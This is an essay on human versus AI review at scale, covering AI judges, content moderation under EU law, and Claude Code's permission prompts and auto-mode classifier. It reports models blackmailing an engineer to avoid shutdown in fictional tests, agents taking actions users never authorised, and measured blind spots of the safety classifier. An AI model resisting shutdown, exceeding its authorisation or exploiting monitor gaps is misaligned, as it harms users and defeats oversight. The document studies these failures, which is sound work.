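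They therefore have to predict what could go wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Where a rubric named a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. HealthBench also has a general criterion against factual errors, but the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge to apply it to a mistake no physician foresaw.

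Agnoli and colleagues had 41,180 criteria to check and wrote that doing so by hand "was not feasible". At a minute each, the checks would have taken one person 686 hours, less than five months of work. Their coders' lack of clinical training was a harder problem. Physicians had already made 60,896 judgments of the same kind for HealthBench, so an organisation that could hire physicians could have managed the number of checks.

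HealthBench uses those judgments to test the AI judge by macro F1, which averages a score for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. About 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge that always gave that answer would be right about 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. On a random sample of 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another.

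How well AI judges match experts varies across other fields. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, found that GPT-4.1 judged about as well as a second expert. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers long research reports, found that AI judges scored at least 12 percentage points below the best human agreement.

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training for tasks that no program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this work, including a project that trained models to follow complex instructions using criteria written by experts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several AI models propose the criteria for each question instead, and another step merges them into a checklist, so people hand over writing the standard as well as applying it.

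### Disputed cases and unfamiliar ones

Even with a written criterion, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answers they graded. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion used explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and that differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones.

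More careful wording would therefore probably settle only a few of these cases. Fuller questions might help slightly more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but these problems also explained only about 3% of the variation.

A case can also be hard for a model because its training included nothing like it, even if people would agree on the answer. Anthropic found this in tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Few people would call that a borderline case, but nearly all of Claude's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats.

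*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fixing this, mostly on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

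Training on situations so close to the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it.

The researchers got equally good test scores, and better audit results, by training on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote these conversations. Finally, it reread each one alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, which had grown long enough to need splitting up, and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

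Nobody had to label the conversations one by one, and none of the conversations resembled the tests. This is good evidence that written principles can guide a model in situations that nobody has reviewed, at least once the model has seen the principles applied with reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they taught two models from different written specifications and then trained both on identical examples. The models ended up with different values. The same examples can fit several rules, and the specification seems to affect which one a model learns.

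These tests don't establish that principles settle disputed cases. Nearly everyone already agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the tests couldn't show what a model does when reasonable people read a principle differently. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

### When the labeller repeats its mistakes

The main objection to AI feedback concerns errors that all point the same way. If 40 contractors make careless mistakes, some favour the better answer and some the worse, and the mistakes largely cancel out over many labels. A single AI judge applies the same habits to every item. For N labels:

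error in the average ≈ shared error + (random error ÷ √N)

Adding labels reduces only the last term. If a judge wrongly prefers the longer answer in 5% of pairs, Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons would include about 9,000 mistakes in favour of length.

Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in PaLM 2. When they showed it the same two summaries in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. Having the model reason through each pair 16 times and averaging the results lowered its agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

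Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), all three judges were stricter than human experts about whether a research plan met a criterion, so a majority vote among them would still have been too strict.

People share errors too. ImageNet's workers accepted pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, and ChatGPT's users tended to reward agreeable answers. Human and AI labels differ in this respect only by degree, and consistent errors are easier to measure and remove. Lee and colleagues corrected for the order effect by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Researchers can also use a smaller set of human labels to correct a biased AI judge, as in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026).

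Defenders of written principles can also reply that people can see a mistake in a rule and correct it everywhere with one edit. In 2022, after too much training, Anthropic's chatbot became preachy and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valued". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though they report no measurements. At Lee and colleagues' prices, relabelling all 182,831 pairs under new principles would cost about $11,000, compared with $122,000 for human labels. Anthropic's older human labels, by contrast, still favoured evasive answers after the company had changed its mind about such answers.

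The reply works when the fault is in the rule and someone has noticed it, but less well when the judge misreads a sound rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested an automatic way to find and repair unclear criteria. They had five AI judges score the same texts, picked out the criteria the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite them. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with the human experts. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved.

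Disagreement among judges can't reveal a mistake they all make. Anthropic's researchers discovered the preachy answers by reading what the chatbot wrote, and Bai and colleagues warn that their method makes people less likely to do such reading. When developers no longer need people to label answers, they can train and release a model that few people have watched in use.

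## Content moderation: human review on appeal and by law

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules, and deciding whether to remove them or suspend the account. Social media platforms have long cited the number of posts as a reason to automate this work. Unlike the developers in the earlier cases, they have users who can complain when a decision is wrong, and European Union law sets rules on who must handle those complaints.

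### One in a million, 500 times a day

*The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes Del Harvey, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, as saying in 2014 that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day at Twitter's size. Even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, she said, the rest came to about 150,000 a month.

Her figures imply 500 million tweets a day. Reading each one for ten seconds would have taken 1.4 million hours a day, or about 280,000 full-time staff. About 83 people could have judged the 150,000 risky tweets a month at five minutes each, so Twitter's difficulty was finding them.

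Even with software to find the risky tweets, people would still have had millions to check. Gillespie cites a nudity detector, the best of its day, that caught 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. With the same accuracy on the tweets Harvey described, a detector would have caught 4,700 of the 5,000 risky ones each day, but it would also have flagged 25 million harmless ones. Spending ten seconds on each flag would have taken about 14,000 people.

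Most platforms therefore publish everything immediately and rely on users to flag posts for moderators to review. In 2009, 150 of Facebook's 850 employees did this work. As the platforms grew, they moved most of it to contractors, who may get only seconds per complaint and usually see the post without its context. By 2016, Facebook's software was reporting more offensive photos than its users, although people still decided what to do about them.

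### The case for automation

The platforms' best example of too much material for human review is the Christchurch massacre of March 2019, which the killer streamed live on Facebook. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) report in *Algorithmic content moderation* that people tried to upload copies of the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and that Facebook's software blocked about 1.2 million of these before they appeared. Facebook also shared hashes of some 800 versions with other companies. At one minute per copy, more than 3,000 people would have had to watch the footage for a full eight-hour shift to review every upload.

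This is a very strong case for automation, but a narrow one, because someone had already judged the video and the software only had to recognise it, as with the lists of known abuse images. Gorwa and colleagues separate such matching from prediction, where a classifier has to make a new judgement, such as whether a post is hateful. They also point out that governments have added to the pressure. Germany's law on online hate speech, for example, gave platforms so little time to remove posts that they more or less had to automate.

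The platforms can also reply that no method would satisfy their critics. Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* holds that moderation at scale is "impossible to do well". At Harvey's figure of 500 million tweets a day, a process that is right 99.9% of the time would still make 500,000 mistakes daily, so journalists will always find dreadful ones. This is a good reason not to judge a platform by its worst mistakes, but it is no reason to prefer software, because human moderators would make many mistakes too.

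### Gillespie on size and scale

Gillespie's 2020 article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, objects to treating platforms' enormous size as a reason why AI is desirable or even inevitable. His earlier essay distinguishes scale from mere size because he thinks growth has changed the problem of moderation as well as enlarging it. On a small forum, the regulars know one another and the person in charge, and can discuss hard cases together. A billion users belong to many overlapping communities whose values conflict, so moderators have no shared standard to apply.

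Gillespie thinks platforms should leave judgments of value, meaning and offence to people, and that automating them may not be possible. He is less categorical about software that only flags posts for a person to judge, as Facebook's did, but he doubts how well it can work because it lacks context, users learn to evade it, and ideas of what is offensive keep changing.

The distinction between size and conflicting values shows a gap in the platforms' argument. There are too many posts for people to read them all, but that doesn't explain why a classifier should settle what counts as an insult in a culture its developers don't know. The distinction is also a problem for defenders of human review, because another 100,000 contractors with a few seconds per post would deal with the size but do little about the conflicting values.

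In *The Fact of Content Moderation*, Gillespie (2023) adds that researchers need not solve the industry's problems on the industry's terms. Those terms include the platforms' business decisions to publish instantly, to serve a billion people under one set of rules, and to spend a certain amount on moderators. Twitter could not have had people read everything before publication. But a platform that can't afford 280,000 readers may still be able to pay moderators to spend five minutes on each complaint instead of five seconds.

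### Douek on overseeing the system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks that regulators and academics pay too much attention to individual posts. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that enforcing a rule over so much speech is a matter of probability and will always involve error. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) concludes that giving users more and more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". She wants regulators to focus on the earlier decisions that shape thousands of cases before any of them arises. A review of her draft in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, mentions one such remedy, separating moderation staff from departments whose motives conflict with theirs.

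Suppose a classifier misclassifies a common word in one language and wrongly removes 100,000 posts a month. If 5% of the users appeal and the reviewers decide every case correctly, they restore 5,000 posts, but the classifier wrongly removes another 100,000 the next month. Correcting the classifier would prevent nearly all of these removals.

But someone has to notice the fault, and 5,000 successful appeals about the same word would be hard to miss. Appeals can supply the evidence for the oversight Douek wants if the platform studies them together, not just one by one. They can also give a person their account back, which system-wide oversight can't do by lowering the error rate. Klonick's 2023 reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, disputes Douek's description of the "standard picture" she sets out to replace.

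### Appeals as a way to choose what people review

An appeal is a form of escalation in which the affected user, rather than a classifier, picks the items for review. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time because users know things about their own posts that the platform doesn't, such as whether a threat was a joke between friends.

To see how much it helps, suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. Appeals come from 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed and 1% of the others.

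| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |

Careful reviewers would reverse 5,000 of the 14,500 appealed decisions, or 34%. If they instead reviewed 14,500 removals picked at random, they would find only about 725 mistakes. In this example, the platform reverses 34% of appealed decisions although only 5% of its removals were wrong, so a reversal rate should not be read as an error rate.

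The EU's Digital Services Act became fully applicable in February 2024. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

The rate may have risen since. *DSA appeals*, a personal website's tally of the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million decided complaints. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of them, or 39%. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing the outcomes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Automattic, which owns the much smaller platform Tumblr, approved 3,488 Tumblr user appeals in the same half-year and rejected 3,935, excluding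 duplicates, a reversal rate of 47%.

The platforms report these numbers themselves, and a reversal doesn't show that a person looked at the post. Still, tens of millions of reversals are good evidence that the first decisions, many of them automatic, contain a lot of mistakes that a second review can find.

### What appeals miss

In the example, 45,000 of the 50,000 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed. Users who don't appeal may have less time than those who do, may write in a language the appeal form doesn't support, or may be wary of drawing attention to themselves. A platform that adjusts its classifiers to reduce successful appeals will mostly serve the users who appeal.

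Appeals are even worse at finding posts that the platform should have removed, since the person who wrote a threat won't complain that it is still up. The Act partly deals with this by letting people who reported a post appeal when the platform leaves it online. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, has found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including both wrongful removals and failures to remove. But these appeals still depend on someone seeing the post and reporting it, which won't happen if a closed group shares illegal pictures and every member wants them there.

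Reporting can also be tedious. On Facebook and Instagram, it used to take 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promise to reduce this to two clicks binding and gave the company four months to do it. This will probably increase the number of reports, even if users post no more illegal material than before.

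Users who lose an internal appeal can go to one of eleven certified bodies outside the platforms, but very few do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) mentions just over 1,800 cases that these bodies reviewed. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about one case for every 9,000 internal appeals.

This outside review also has problems. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, note that all eleven bodies are free to users and that the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. They argue that the fees were meant to encourage quality but now encourage quantity. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, in which the platform never sent the disputed content and the centre found for the user on procedural grounds. These count as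 decisions even though no outside reviewer has judged the post.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws deal with human review directly. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and is strictest with those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to that group in August, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. The Act does not list moderating posts as a high-risk use.

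| Provision | What it requires | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | People can oversee the system, override its output and stop it | Not yet |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Not yet |

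The AI Act's duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July and delayed those duties. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Article 20(6) applies only to decisions that someone has complained about, so it does not require people to review every post, or even every removal. Its wording leaves open how much a person must do in each case. A strict reading requires a person to consider every complaint, while a looser one could allow software to draft the decisions and staff to approve them in batches.

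The platforms don't need the looser reading to handle the volume of complaints. At five minutes each, the 45.3 million complaints in *DSA appeals* would have taken about 4,200 people working full-time for the half-year, spread over all the largest platforms. Meta, Google and TikTok, which received most of the complaints, are large enough to afford that. The reviewers would also need to know the languages and the local context, and finding such people is harder than covering the hours.

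The general duty in Article 14 doesn't require per-item review either. It requires a system that people can understand, interrupt and overrule, with oversight in proportion to the risk. The people in charge should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) objects that a regulation can guarantee that people can intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so.

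The two-person check is per-item review by two people, but it covers only identifications that someone means to act on, which keeps the workload manageable. If a camera system scans 100,000 faces a day and reports ten matches, the law requires at most twenty human judgments. Nobody checks the other 99,990 faces, so the rule protects people from wrongful identification but doesn't catch suspects the system misses.

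A second check also helps less than one might hope, because two people looking at the same blurred picture of a lookalike will tend to make the same mistake. If each person missed 20% of false matches independently, both would miss only 4%, but shared mistakes raise that figure. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the second check where the requirement is deemed disproportionate, although a wrong identification could do the most harm in their work.

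### When review becomes nominal

These rules assume reviewers have enough time to do the job. Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that they won't, because AI output keeps growing past the limit of what people can check. Review then becomes a formality, and the reviewer takes the blame because legal responsibility stays with people.

Naito's later paper on patent offices and courts, discussed earlier, limits the claim to fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish that an output is correct, a human reviewer or an organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit. In those fields, review becomes nominal once the volume exceeds what reviewers can handle persistently, rather than in a brief surge.

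The decline can be hard to see from inside the institution. If the volume and the number of errors both double, and overworked reviewers catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%, they catch as many as before. The institution's records of caught errors look the same, although six times as many errors get through.

Naito doesn't expect better AI to solve this. In his example, a drug agency that wrongly approves 0.1% of 1,000 applications lets through one harmful drug a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the agency lets through ten. The calculation is right, but it leaves out the good drugs among the other 99,990 applications, which might well be worth the extra harm. People are also tempted to check less when systems are more accurate, a problem that also arises when users approve an AI agent's commands one by one.

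The first paper proposes limiting AI output to what people can check. The second works out how an institution might do that without judging content. It would fix the hours of review it can properly provide, say 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. Each verified person could make a limited number of submissions. Software would score each submission by things it can count, such as pages and references, and anyone who exceeded the limits would have to give up time, for instance by waiting two hours or more at an office for each extra submission. Naito prefers this to a fee because rich applicants could pay any fee that poor ones could afford. He offers the office wait only to show that the requirements can be met together, and hopes someone will find a better method.

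In Naito's simulations, this plan delays overload from the fifth year to the eighth in the median case. Most of that advantage is lost if people learn to game the score within about six years. The limit on submissions per person is more robust. As Naito says, the results depend on assumed growth rates, and he has not measured the capacity of any real institution.

Content moderation meets only some of his conditions. Anyone can post, and no mechanical test can settle whether a post is hateful. But wrong removals are usually reversible, because the platform can restore the post. Where the harm is severe, as with a credible threat, a review queue helps only if the platform holds the post until someone has read it, which means giving up instant publication.

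The appeal figures also count against the strongest version of the argument. The platforms reversed 30% of the decisions appealed, whereas reviewers who merely approved whatever the software had done would have reversed almost none. Reviewers may have avoided overload because only a small share of users appeal, which limits the number of cases much as Naito proposes.

Meta's 11 to 20 clicks worked in a similar way. They made each report take a little longer, and presumably reduced the number of reports without anyone judging their content. They would have put off people with genuine complaints as well as careless ones, and the Commission had Meta remove the clicks. Naito acknowledges that such burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources.

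He also suggests testing directly whether review has become nominal by planting known errors among the items and counting how many the reviewers catch. A platform could do this with appeals. If it added 1,000 cases with settled answers to the queue each month, at five minutes each, reviewers would spend about 83 hours on them. Unlike the reversal rate, the result would show how often reviewers were right.

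## Claude Code: approving an agent's commands one by one

In 2026 Anthropic ran the kind of test that Naito suggests, planting dangerous requests among harmless ones to see how many of the dangerous ones reviewers would catch. The requests came from Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads and edits files, runs programs and fetches web pages on a user's computer. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Developers call each request for approval a permission prompt. This is full per-item review, because the user reads each proposed action and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Manual mode was the default until August 2026.

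One person could review all the prompts. Anthropic writes that they require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reviewing 200 prompts would take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. At a minute each, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is a heavy burden but possible.

Delay is a bigger obstacle, because the agent waits at every prompt. A user who goes to lunch may come back to find that it stopped a minute after they left. The other obstacle is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests that were nearly all harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact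 or uncertain actions should go to a person.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

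The approval rate alone can't show that users are careless. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, one is dangerous and 29 are unwanted for ordinary reasons, such as running the wrong test. A perfect reviewer rejects all 30 and approves 97%, while one who misses only the dangerous prompt approves 97.1%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean either that users had grown tired of reading or that the agent had got better at proposing what they wanted.

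Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing every shell command and another 43% having rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Many users had already given up per-item review while it was still the default.

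*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review doesn't make up for these approvals, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

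Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Warnings alone may therefore not help much, although the pattern may also arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

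Measuring what people miss requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

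Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
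|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have blocked 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. These commands were probably harder for people to recognise too, which makes a second check less useful, as with the two-person check that EU law requires for biometric matches.

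The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

But testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the misses. They may not have understood what the commands did, or may not have cared much what happened to a test environment.

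The main weakness of the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own code or on real projects. People whose own database is at risk have more reason to read a prompt, and they also know which files matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer in a hurry. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real users catch dangerous commands. Still, users would have to catch them about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

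The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each would have blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-positive rate. Anthropic had measured that rate separately in March.

Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in the result. It made auto mode the default on several plans a week after publishing the study, and says business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion, agreeing that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden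 in what the agent reads.

For its other comparison, Anthropic used sessions from real projects. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

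These users had something to lose, so the result answers part of the objection to the tester experiment. But they chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the prompts were helping. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions in either mode.

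### How auto mode replaces the prompts

Auto mode handles an agent's actions in three ways. Claude Code has a built-in allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and these run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user or another AI model can review and undo them afterwards. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier. Users' own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would let nearly any command skip the classifier.

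The classifier is a language model with a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data irreversibly or sending private data outside the company. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to allow something it should block. It has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and an action doesn't count as authorised just because it helps with the user's goal.

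It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The slower check therefore runs on only a small share of actions.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. As with SAM 3's verifiers, this escalation doesn't catch the harmful commands that the classifier approves.

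On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Nine misses in 52 cases

In March Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. It measured them on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial examples of an agent sending private data elsewhere.

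| | Harmless actions blocked (ordinary work) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 ordinary actions were harmless, the filter would flag 850 of them and the second stage would clear all but 40. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the false-negative rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

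Anthropic could instead have sent everything that the filter flagged to the user. That would spare users more than nine in ten prompts and let only 6.6% of dangerous actions through unseen. But if users caught dangerous actions at the testers' rate of 13.6%, they and the filter together would catch only about 13% of all dangerous actions. Users might do better if they saw fewer prompts and knew that a filter had flagged each one, but they would have to catch about 89% of the flagged dangerous actions to match the second stage.

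The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is too few to measure the rate precisely. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 30%. If a later version missed five of 52, the improvement could easily be luck.

The 52 cases weren't a random sample either. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had rejected or that someone had flagged afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases. Still, they show that the classifier misses a meaningful share of real overreach, and they helped Anthropic find out why.

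In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly permit it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

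In March the company wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone carefully checking every action. It called the mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, after the tester experiment, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the systems customers depend on.

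This advice is compatible with the experiment if such changes are rare and the user treats them differently from everything else. It would help a user much less if the one important command came as the sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon.

### Rules that the user never stated

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's instructions are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague about which jobs or files the user meant. The agent attempted 142 actions beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 (81%) through.

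Some of these were types of changes that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70%. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic's cases came up in ordinary work.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up, explains much of the problem. The researchers ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

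Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. A more capable classifier can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, and switching to stronger models did not reliably help.

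The user, however, would usually know the rule. This gives a person reviewing each command an advantage over a classifier. The tester experiment couldn't measure that advantage because the testers had no files or colleagues of their own to protect. Appeals are useful in content moderation for the same reason.

But users don't have to read every command to apply what they know, because they can write the rule down once. Yang and colleagues added a statement to each request saying what the agent could touch, such as only files in a given project that belonged to the user. On the same recorded actions, the share of forbidden ones that Claude Code's classifier missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted ones it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from a fresh run of the original requests. Over three such runs, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions,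 so its verdicts vary a good deal.)

The statement also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks with it, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. The researchers had taken the statements from the answer key, so no rules were missing. Real users will forget some of their own rules, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete statements.

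### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that people pay more attention when the items are fewer and larger. Three seconds is seldom enough to understand an unfamiliar command, but a user who spends that long on each of 100 commands could instead spend the same five minutes on one plan, which may be enough to understand it.

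The gap does not prove this, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting a plan is a natural way to ask for changes. A better test would be to plant faults in plans and count how many users notice, as Anthropic did with commands.

Interview findings are consistent with the rejection rates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers focused on setting limits, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished work, and they rarely watched it in progress. Several had found that time spent on the plan meant fewer corrections later. But usage data from Claude Code suggests that some people do keep watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy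 rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often than other users did.

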